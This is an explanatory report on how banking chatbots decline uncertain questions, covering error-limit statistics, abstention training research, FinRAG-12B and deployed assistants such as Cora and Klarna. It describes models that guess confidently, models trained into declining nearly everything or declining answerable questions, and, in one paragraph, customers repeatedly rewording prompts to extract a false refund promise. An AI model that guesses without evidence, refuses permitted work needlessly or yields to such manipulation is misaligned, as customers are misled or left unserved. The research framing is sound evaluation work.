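Repeated questions add less evidence than they seem to. Lee and colleagues had about five answers to each of 500 problems, and several models tended to fail on the same hard problems. When they counted each problem only once, the error bounds became wider. A bank that tests 50 wordings of one question about card fees should treat them as closer to one observation than to 50, because one wrong line in the price list would make all the answers wrong.

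Graders will disagree, and at a 1% limit a few disputes can decide the result. Suppose two people independently grade 1,000 answers, agree that three are wrong, and disagree about six more. With three errors the bound is 0.77% and the chatbot passes, but with nine it is 1.57% and the chatbot fails. The bank should decide beforehand how to settle disputes, for example by sending them to a third person who doesn't know how many errors the test allows. If no third grader is available, the safe choice is to count every dispute as an error.

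Both graders may also miss the same error, especially when an answer is fluent and the contract is long. The bank can check for this by slipping in some answers it knows are wrong. If the graders catch only 40 out of 50, they are missing about a fifth of errors. With four detected errors in 1,000 answers, the estimated bound would then rise from 0.91% to about 1.14%, and the chatbot would no longer pass.

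### Separate limits for products and customers

A chatbot can meet its overall error limit while far exceeding it for one group of customers. Zhou and Wang found this problem in software that detects faults in machines from their sound. When they set a threshold on some types of machine and tested it on others, the error rate exceeded the limit in 63% of the runs that included valves, the hardest type, and in none of the other runs. At a bank, the equivalent of valves might be mortgage questions or customers who write in their second language.

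*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measured the same problem with small language models answering multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated violations on a set of science questions for two of the three models. But the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for one of those models and from 70% to 48% for the other.

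Coverage falls partly because each group needs its own proof. A bank with ten product lines and a 1% error limit can show with 95% confidence that its chatbot meets the limit overall if it tests 299 answers and finds no errors. To be 95% confident that all ten lines meet the limit, the bank has to test each line at 99.5% confidence, which takes at least 528 error-free answers per line, or 5,280 in total. The bank should choose a small number of groups before it sees any results. Five groups based on how much harm an error could do are probably more useful than 30 based on the bank's organisation chart.

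Some groups of questions are too small to prove a low error limit. If the bank can find only 40 questions about inherited accounts, and the model gets all 40 right, the bank can conclude only that the error rate is below about 7%. It can set a looser limit and watch the group closely, or send those questions to staff until it has more evidence.

Rare, severe errors are even harder to rule out by sampling. Proving that fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 does serious harm takes almost 30,000 answers with no such case. A more practical approach is to find the questions where a severe error could happen and sample them on purpose. If 0.8% of questions are about early repayment charges, a random sample of 1,000 contains about eight of them. The bank can instead draw 300 of these questions from its records and report the result separately, because adding them to the main sample would distort the overall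 error rate.

### What the proof doesn't cover

The proof applies to the exact system the bank tested. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* describes its guarantee as covering the complete frozen pipeline, from the first draft to the decision to release it. For a bank, that includes the model version, the instructions, the document search, the confidence signal and the threshold. If the supplier updates the model, the bank needs a new test, even if the new model is better on average.

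A change in the mix of questions can push the error rate over the limit even if the system stays the same. Suppose the chatbot answers the 7,000 easy and 2,000 medium questions in the example, with an error rate of 1.9%. If an interest rate rise changes the mix to 5,000 easy and 4,000 medium, the error rate rises to 2.8%. In Zhou and Wang's tests on invented data, even properly proved thresholds failed to keep errors within their limits in 9% to 30% of trials when the test contained new groups, compared with at most 1% when it didn't. Using the strictest threshold from any known group mostly fixed this, but at a 10% limit it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

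*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) offers a partial remedy: the bank gives more weight to the calibration questions it expects to resemble new ones. The guarantee loosens as new questions differ more from the old ones. The bank usually can't measure that difference directly, so it has to keep grading answers after release.

Changes to documents are easier to miss because the customers' questions look the same. If the bank raises a fee on Monday and the search index still holds Friday's price list, every answer about that fee is wrong, yet the confidence scores may not drop. The bank can rerun the affected test questions whenever a document changes, which takes much less work than proving the error limit again in full.

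The proof does not cover deliberate manipulation. A random sample shows how often the chatbot fails on ordinary questions, but someone trying to extract a false promise of a fee refund can try 200 wordings and needs only one to work. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, that person has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank has to test for manipulation separately, by having people try to mislead the chatbot before customers can use it.

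## Training a model to decline

Software outside the model can decline to answer by withholding a draft whose confidence score is too low. A developer can also train the model itself to reply "I don't know", but the usual way of grading models discourages this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in an exam because a blank scores nothing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores 0. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

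*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two older OpenAI models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower only because it declined some questions. Only one of the ten widely used tests they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. A bank that chooses its supplier by accuracy scores may therefore get the model that guesses most.

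Models also make things up because of their first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The terms of a customer's mortgage are a more extreme case, since they shouldn't appear in the training text at all.

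### A score that makes declining pay

Kalai and colleagues propose to give a right answer 1 point, a decline 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the chance of being right above which the model should answer. If that chance is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, 9 for 0.9 and 24 for 0.96.

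The last of these is the bank's threshold from the cost example, before accounting for staff errors. The score is Chow's rule in different units. In the example, a referral cost $8 and a wrong answer cost $200. Compared with a referral, a right answer saves $8 and a wrong answer costs $192 more, which is 24 times the saving.

Under the proposal, each test question would also state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. The proposal is about tests, but a developer can use the same score as a reward in training.

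### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The simplest training method is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes how one such method, R-Tuning, prepares these examples. The developer asks the model questions with known answers, labels those it can't answer "I don't know", and trains it on the result. These labels go out of date. If a later version of the model has learned what an overdraft is, training on the old label teaches it to decline a question it could now answer.

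In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL, a leading method, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a decline and −1 for a wrong answer. This scoring favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above a threshold of 50%, so a model that learned it perfectly would still answer questions with a 60% chance of being right. UCPO, a newer method, adjusts the reward for declining during training.

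A bank that wanted a threshold of 0.96 might think of raising TruthRL's penalty from 1 to 24. This can go badly wrong.

### How a model can stop answering altogether

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty for errors can train a model to decline everything. The danger arises when answering every question would lose points overall, as it would with the bank's 10,000 questions. The chatbot would get 9,530 right and 470 wrong, for a score of 9,530 − 24 × 470, or −1,750. Declining everything scores 0. Answering only the 7,000 easy questions scores 5,250, but the model may never learn to do that in training.

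Suppose the model starts out answering nearly everything and loses points on average. Training then lowers its tendency to answer. Much of the model is shared between easy and hard questions, so the tendency falls for both. The model would earn points by answering the easy questions, but as answers become rare, training includes too few of them for the model to learn this. If *p* is now the probability of answering, the reward changes the tendency to answer at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, and 250 times smaller when it answers once in a thousand.

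Developers usually add a second penalty, called a KL penalty, for drifting too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that this penalty's pull back towards the original model shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering. Because this looks like steady improvement on a chart, developers have to track coverage too.

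One experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 500 trivia questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control experiment without the reward on the hard questions in the training mix, the median stayed at 1.000. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the probability of answering fell just as quickly, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though that was a single run.

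The researchers chose the training mix to meet the condition for collapse, so the experiment can't show how often collapse happens in practice. A lower penalty makes collapse less likely. The bank's other threshold, 0.94, allows for staff errors. At that threshold, answering everything scores above zero because 95.3% of the answers are right, so the condition no longer holds.

The training method can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, adjusts each reply's score by subtracting the average for a group of replies to the same question and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight replies decline and the eighth is wrong, the wrong reply's adjusted score is about −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 or 24, because the division removes the size of the penalty. A single right answer among seven declines gets about +2.6. So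 once answers are rare, a model meant to learn a threshold of 0.96 is learning one of 0.5.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The alternative that Che and colleagues recommend is to make the model answer every training question and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The threshold comes in only when customers use the system. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their experiments was

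2*y* + 1 − (*y* − *c*)²

The part after 2*y* is the Brier score, which is highest on average when the reported confidence matches the answer's real chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.70.

Training on the Brier score alone would make the model worse at hard questions. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, reported at 0.3, scores 0.79 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0, scores the maximum of 1. The 2*y* term prevents this by raising the first answer's average to 1.39 and leaving the second at 1.

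This reward raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same mix of questions that had stopped it from answering. The larger model, again in a single run, reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In both cases a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words, the only form in which a bank can get it from many suppliers.

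### Naming the missing information

Developers can also reward a model for identifying what is missing when it declines. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way in *Abstain-R1*.

Researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable because of a missing condition or a similar fault. On an unanswerable problem, the model received a reward of 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly explained what was wrong. On an answerable problem, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining.

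The table gives results on their own test, which covers several subjects.

| System | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and named the problem | Declined answerable questions | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| First fine-tuning stage only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
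| Fine-tuning on many more examples | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 for declining | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| 32B model with five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 60.1% | 15.0% | 70.8% |

Removing the −1 penalty for needless declines nearly doubled the share of answerable questions that the model declined, which is a good reason to include such a penalty in any training of this kind. Even with the penalty, learning to decline lowered accuracy on answerable questions. A version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more than Abstain-R1.

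Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, achieved most of the gain without training. A model ten times larger with the same kind of prompt did better than Abstain-R1 in three of the four columns. A bank should try prompting with examples before it pays for training.

The training also carried over only partly to other tests. The rate of declining unanswerable questions rose by 59 points on the researchers' own test, which shares its sources with the fine-tuning examples. It rose by 10 points (from 30.0% to 40.1%) and 9 points (from 82.3% to 91.4%) on two tests that the model had not seen in training. Of these two, only the second started too high to allow a 59-point rise.

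On an answerable question, Abstain-R1's reward is 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for declining, so guessing scores better than declining even when the answer is likely to be wrong. The model therefore learns to decline when information is missing, but not when its answer might be wrong. This problem matters more in finance than in mathematics. A bank that copied the method would need to add a penalty for wrong answers and then watch for the collapse described above.

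### Telling the model which threshold to use

If a model could follow a threshold for declining written in its instructions, a bank would need neither special training nor separate software. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models can do this. The main test put short factual questions to 12 versions of four models, taken from three stages of their training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The instructions followed the wording of Kalai and colleagues and stated the threshold and the reward for declining. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

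| Average decline rate | No threshold stated | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line that mentions abstaining raised the decline rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The mention of abstaining drove the increase in declines, and the threshold's value had little effect.

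The rate had little room to rise because the model already declined 93% of questions. Moon also tried eight other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some of them declined only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line added, yet their rates barely changed either. Across all eight, the change was between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

Individual decisions were inconsistent as well. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Without the added line, decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions broke this rule at least once across five thresholds, and for one version the figure was 40%.

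To check whether the models had followed the threshold but misjudged their own chances of being right, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored much higher, at 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4, but their decline rates on real questions rose by only about 3 points.

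In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. The models generally declined more questions as the stated confidence threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right. Each would have scored higher by declining every question. All four models have newer successors, and SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so a current model reading a bank's documents could do far better. But a bank that writes "answer only if you are 96% sure" in its instructions has no reason to assume that 96% of the answers will be right.

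A simple check outside the prompt improved every model's score at every penalty. The researchers had each model answer twice and counted the response as a decline if another call to the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

Moon also tried to train one of the small models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds. The training examples stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, with the right decision for each. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in the examples. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75).

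Both versions had a worse fault, which was that a simple instruction about length could stop them from declining. At a threshold of 0.75, the first version answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered more than 93%. Bank customers type such things all the time, and a control they can switch off by accident gives little protection. The model has only 7 billion parameters, and the same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so other models may keep declining when such phrases are added. A bank can easily check by rerunning its test questions with a few ordinary phrases added.

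### Trained declining and an outside threshold compared

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares a model trained to decline with one that uses an outside threshold at equal coverage, adjusting the threshold until both answer the same number of questions. Training can then reduce the remaining errors by improving the answers or the choice of which questions to decline.

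errors left = original errors − (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) − errors withheld

Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and two systems built on it each decline 400 questions. The first applies an outside threshold, which withholds 300 of the wrong answers and leaves the rest unchanged, so 100 of the 600 answers given are wrong, or 17%. The second trains the model to decline, and its 400 declines also remove 300 of the original errors. But training has also corrected 40 of the remaining wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong, so 70 errors remain, or 12%. The trained model is safer, although it is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

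TruthRL found a similar pattern when it tested its training method on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions the trained models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong on average. That figure was 59.5% for questions declined by an outside threshold on token probabilities, and 84.6% for those declined by a threshold on agreement in meaning among repeated answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

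The researchers therefore trained the same models to answer correctly, with no reward for declining, and then applied an outside threshold. The table compares average selective error rates, with the outside thresholds set to match each trained method's coverage. Both thresholds use a classifier trained on the model's activations.

| Trained method | Its error rate | Outside threshold, original model | Outside threshold, model trained for accuracy |
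|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold applied outside the model beat R-Tuning and UCPO even without extra training. TruthRL beat the threshold when it was applied to the original model, but narrowly lost once that model had also been trained for accuracy. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for declining, the threshold's average lead was 1.5 points. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. The two approaches therefore seem about equal in accuracy.

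An outside threshold gives a bank much more control over coverage than a decline reward set in training. Retraining TruthRL with a decline reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, and lowering the reward didn't always make the model answer more. With an outside threshold, the bank can get any coverage it wants from the same model.

The models were small and answered from memory, so these error rates are far too high for a bank. It is still unknown how the two approaches compare when a large model reads a customer's contract. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* lists larger models and retrieval among the things left to test.

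### The choice for a regulated firm

A regulated firm should generally keep the threshold for declining due to uncertainty outside the model. If costs change, the firm then only has to change and document one setting, instead of retraining the model and measuring the new decline rate. A model trained to decline also gives a validator only one decline rate to test, and nobody can tell from its parameters why it has that rate.

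An outside threshold still works only if the graded examples resemble the real questions. Moon set one using trivia questions from TriviaQA, then applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than declining everything. The number of graded examples also matters. In a separate test on OLMo 3, a threshold set with 100 graded answers did worse than declining everything, while one set with 200 did slightly better.

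Training is most useful for improving the answers themselves. A bank that runs an open model can train it for accuracy on its own products, then refit the confidence signal. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, accuracy training often made the Llama model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a classifier refitted after training still worked well. Training to decline may also be worthwhile when the only available signal is weak, such as token probabilities, or when the model should ask for a missing date or document.

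Most banks buy a model that its supplier has already trained, possibly to decline some questions. A threshold applied outside the model can then make the system decline more often, but it can't recover answers that the model never drafted. If the model declines 15% of questions, no threshold will bring the decline rate down to 10%. The bank should log the model's own declines separately from those caused by the threshold, because it can reduce the threshold's declines by changing a setting, but reducing the model's own may require a different prompt or a different model.

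A bank shouldn't rely on training for the declines that the law requires. A model trained not to recommend funds may still recommend one when a customer phrases the request in a new way, so the bank has to check the model's drafts.

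## Deployed financial assistants and what happens to declined questions

A bank that buys a model already trained to decline seldom learns how the supplier trained it. As an exception, *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kasisto, a supplier of AI assistants to banks, built a model that answers customers' questions from a bank's own documents. More than 40 financial institutions use the model. In the paper's opening example, a customer asks about the penalty for paying off a mortgage early. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model should reply "I don't know".

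### How FinRAG-12B learned to decline

The developers started with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and fine-tuned it on 98,648 examples. Most of these show a question, some documents and an answer that cites them. The other 17,795 come from real banking conversations. Each pairs a customer's question with documents on the right topic that don't contain the answer, with "I don't know" as the target reply.

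A model trained on too few of these refusal examples would guess, and one trained on too many would decline questions it could answer. The developers tried shares from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points, and chose 22%. They report that the model answered far fewer of the answerable questions when the share was above 26%. They give no results for the other ten settings, so a bank can't see how much worse 18% or 26% would have been.

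The 22% figure is also hard to replicate. The 17,795 refusal examples equal 22% of the other 80,853 examples, but they make up 18% of the full 98,648. The search changed the percentage in steps of two points, so 18% and 22% are different settings. Training also had two stages, and all the refusal examples were in the second, where they made up 46% of the data.

The order of training seems to have mattered at least as much as the share. The model declined 46.5% of the test questions when the developers mixed all the data together, but only 13.2% when they trained it in two stages. A bank that copied the share but not the stages could end up with a model that declines more than three times as often.

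### The test on 258 questions

The developers tested the model on 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each question came with five passages, which in some cases didn't contain the answer. The table converts the published percentages into counts. The last four rows show versions of the model that the developers trained to compare different ways of using the data.

| Model | Questions declined | Right to decline | F1 |
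|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before fine-tuning | 11 (4.3%) | Not published | 0.964 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 (20.2%) | Not published | 0.900 |
| FinRAG-12B | 31 (12.0%) | Not published | 0.936 |
| External data only | 1 (0.4%) | 0 | 0.972 |
| Internal data only | 45 (17.4%) | 24 (53%) | 0.913 |
| All data at once | 120 (46.5%) | 47 (39%) | 0.706 |
| All data in two stages | 34 (13.2%) | 19 (56%) | 0.938 |

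Katerenchuk and colleagues conclude that the original Gemma declined too few questions, GPT-4.1 declined too many and FinRAG-12B struck a balance. Whether they are right depends on how many of the 258 questions were unanswerable, which they don't state. Gemma's rate would be about right if 5% were unanswerable, and GPT-4.1's would be if 20% were.

The published figures do narrow it down. The version trained on all the data at once correctly declined 47 questions, so at least 47 (18%) were unanswerable. Its F1 gives an upper limit. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of answerable questions that it answers:

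F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 0.706 requires a recall of at least about 55%, even if precision is perfect. The 73 questions that this version needlessly declined were therefore at most 45% of the answerable ones. So at least 161 of the 258 questions were answerable, and at most 97 (38%) were unanswerable.

The right share of questions to decline could have been anywhere from 18% to 38%. FinRAG-12B declined 31 questions, so even if every decline was right, it answered at least 16 that it should have declined. Some of its declines were probably wrong, since only 56% were right in the nearly identical two-stage version. If the same share applies to FinRAG-12B, it declined about 17 questions correctly and about 14 needlessly, and it answered between 30 and 80 without the necessary evidence, or 13% to 35% of its 227 answers. GPT-4.1 declined 20.2% of the questions,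 which is within the possible range, so it is unclear whether it declined too many. GPT-4.1's lower F1 suggests that some of its declines were needless, but there is no count of them.

The F1 scores don't resolve this, because they exclude answers to unanswerable questions. The version trained on external data declined only one question, which it should have answered, so it must have answered every unanswerable one. If those answers had counted as errors, its precision would have been at most 82% and its F1 at most about 0.90, but its published F1 is 0.972, the highest of all. A bank that chose a model by F1 would therefore choose the one that almost never declines.

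The sample is also small, at 258 questions, so FinRAG-12B's true decline rate could plausibly be from 8% to 17%. The gap between its rate and GPT-4.1's is too wide to be chance, since both models were given the same questions. But the 56% comes from only 34 declines, and the true share could be from about 40% to 70%. Only "I don't know" and close variants count as declines, so a hedged reply may count as an answer.

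The prompt, which tells the model to reply "I don't know" if none of the sources are *relevant*, may explain some of the missed declines. In the unanswerable test questions, the sources are relevant but insufficient. A general price list is relevant to a question about one customer's repayment charge, so a model that follows the instruction literally should answer. A bank can quickly fix the wording and measure the difference.

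FinRAG-12B costs about $0.001 per question, compared with $0.02 to $0.05 for GPT-4.1. That saving is small compared with the cost of errors. If a wrong answer costs $200, as in the earlier example, raising the error rate by one percentage point adds an average of $2 per answer.

### Resolved questions at one credit union

Katerenchuk and colleagues also compared FinRAG-12B with an older model in real use. They sampled 3,297 questions that customers of a large American credit union had asked between May and December 2025. Both models used the same document search and the same documents.

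| | Older model | FinRAG-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 1,044 | 2,253 |
| Resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Unresolved | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Customers satisfied | 59.5% | 62.9% |

The resolution rate rose by 7.1 percentage points. Allowing only for sampling error, the true gain is between about 4 and 10 points. The cause is less certain because the developers don't report whether they assigned customers to the two models at random. If the older model handled the earlier months, a change in what customers asked could explain part of the gain.

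They describe a resolved question as one that didn't go to a person, but don't explain who or what classified each conversation. This resolution rate doesn't measure how many answers were right. Suppose the contract sets a repayment charge of 3% and the model tells the customer 2%. The customer has no reason to doubt this and leaves, so the question probably counts as resolved. If the model passes a disputed payment to staff, as it should, the question counts as unresolved. A model could therefore raise its resolution rate by guessing more.

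The increase in satisfaction was small enough to be chance. The margin of error is wider than 3,297 ratings would give, which implies that only a little over a third of the questions were rated. These figures come with no error rate or decline rate from live use, for this credit union or any of the other institutions. The 12.0% comes entirely from the 258 test questions.

### What other firms have published

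NatWest's assistant, Cora, is one of the better documented in Britain, but the published evidence is mostly satisfaction scores. NatWest said, as reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, that generative AI had improved customer satisfaction by 150% and reduced how often a human adviser had to take over. IBM, which helped build the system, gives the same figure but limits it to "some answers". A 150% improvement multiplies a score by 2.5. If the score is the percentage of satisfied customers, it started at 40% or lower, so the gain may have come from answers that customers had rated poorly.

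IBM also says Cora successfully addressed nearly 11 million enquiries in a year, but doesn't define success. NatWest doesn't appear to have published the share of questions that Cora declines, refers or gets wrong.

NatWest Group has at least been widening Cora's scope gradually. It limited the generative version to certain kinds of enquiry when it began a pilot in 2024. In February 2026 it announced that 25,000 customers would soon be able to ask a new assistant, built on OpenAI's models, about their recent spending. Questions about spending are a sensible place to start because software can check the answers against the customer's transactions.

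In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bot sorts incoming calls, according to Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports, but within weeks it conceded that calls had risen. Managers had been offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank called its decision an error and kept the roles. The Finance Sector Union credited weeks of pressure from workers for the reversal, Information Age reports.

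Even if the bot had saved 2,000 calls a week, that seems too few to replace 45 people. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, the work of roughly nine full-time staff. Each call would have to take about 50 minutes to occupy 45 people. A simple bot is also likely to handle the shorter calls, so the remaining calls take longer on average. A bank that budgets for referrals should use the length of the calls its bot will pass on, not the average for all calls before it introduced the bot.

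Klarna, the Swedish payments company, made the same reversal more slowly. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, with satisfaction on a par with human staff and 25% fewer repeat enquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would hire people so that customers could always reach one. Some customers in the chats the assistant handled may have received a poor answer or given up, so the two-thirds figure does not measure coverage.

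The large American banks have published bigger numbers, but these are less useful for estimating how often an assistant declines to answer. Bank of America reported in 2025 that more than 98% of people who used its assistant, Erica, found the information they needed. Erica was not then a generative system, so its results are a poor guide to a language model's. Wells Fargo's chief information officer told VentureBeat the same year that its assistant, Fargo, had handled about 245 million interactions in 2024. Fargo used a language model to identify what the customer wanted, and the bank's own systems did the rest. At Morgan Stanley, according to OpenAI, 98% of adviser teams use an assistant that searches the firm's internal documents. This shows that advisers find it useful, but they could do so whether its error rate was 1% or 10%.

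None of these measures treats wrong answers and proper referrals as a regulated firm should:

| Published measure | A wrong answer that the customer believes | A question correctly passed to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions resolved (FinRAG-12B) | Probably a success | A failure |
| Users who found what they needed (Erica) | A success | Often a failure |
| Customer satisfaction (Cora) | Often a high score | Depends on the wait |
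| Calls avoided (Commonwealth Bank) | A success unless the customer calls back | A failure |
| Fewer repeat enquiries (Klarna) | A success until the customer discovers the mistake | A success if staff settle it |

Klarna's measure is the most informative because many wrong answers eventually bring the customer back, but it is slow. A customer who is told the wrong repayment charge in March may not find out until the house sale completes in August.

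### AI Live Testing in Britain

Better figures may come from AI Live Testing, in which the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, work with firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* lists NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows (part of Lloyds Banking Group) among the first group, which joined in late 2025. A second group began testing in April 2026. One of its projects uses AI to deliver targeted support for investments, the new category between information and individual advice. That project could provide evidence on whether a model keeps to a prepared suggestion when a customer volunteers details about a divorce or a house move.

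There are no results yet. In *FS25/5*, which set out the scheme, the FCA promised an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. The report would be most useful if it gave each system's decline rate, selective error rate and share of needless declines, but the FCA hasn't committed to that.

Meanwhile, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples drawn partly from the tests. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. They add no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), but they do cover separate testing of results for different groups of customers. In November the FCA (2026) also opened a collection of real examples of AI in financial firms.

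Few British firms may have much to report about declined questions so far. The Bank of England and the FCA jointly ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 firms answered its detailed questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these firms used AI agents, but only 16%, about 17 firms, used them for automated communication with customers, or 34% including plans for the next year. Nearly all had an AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. The survey covers far more than chatbots, but a firm without ongoing monitoring is unlikely to know its chatbot's decline rate, let alone publish it.

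### Passing the question to a person

With FinRAG-12B, 66.7% of the credit union's customers who gave a rating were satisfied when their question was resolved, compared with 25.9% when it wasn't. The gap was almost the same with the older model. Some of the gap must reflect harder problems rather than the lack of an answer. Still, some customers were satisfied without a resolution, so a decline doesn't have to end badly.

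A good referral depends on what the employee receives. The customer's message alone is often too little, because it may be the fifth in a conversation. For the early repayment question, a useful handover might contain the following:

- the customer's question, and anything they have already confirmed, such as which of their two mortgages they mean
- the reason for the decline, for example that the search found no contract for this account
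- the documents the system did find, with their dates
- the time of the customer's first message, in case a legal deadline applies

An employee who knows why the chatbot declined can open the right contract immediately. Otherwise, they may repeat the same search and also find only the general price list. If the chatbot declined because of a legal restriction, the handover should identify the restriction, so that an employee without permission to advise doesn't recommend the fund that the chatbot declined to recommend.

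Customers most readily notice having to repeat themselves. Writing about an FCA review of how firms support customers, Stevens, of the British charity Money and Mental Health, praises a conversation in which staff quickly recognised the customer's vulnerability and the customer didn't have to tell their story again. The example doesn't involve AI, but a chatbot that makes a distressed customer start over with a stranger would take away that benefit. Ulster Bank, part of NatWest's group, promises business customers something similar, saying that Cora passes questions to an "informed human advisor" when necessary. It would be worth measuring how much the adviser knows at that point, which a bank could do by counting how often staff ask for something the customer has already typed.

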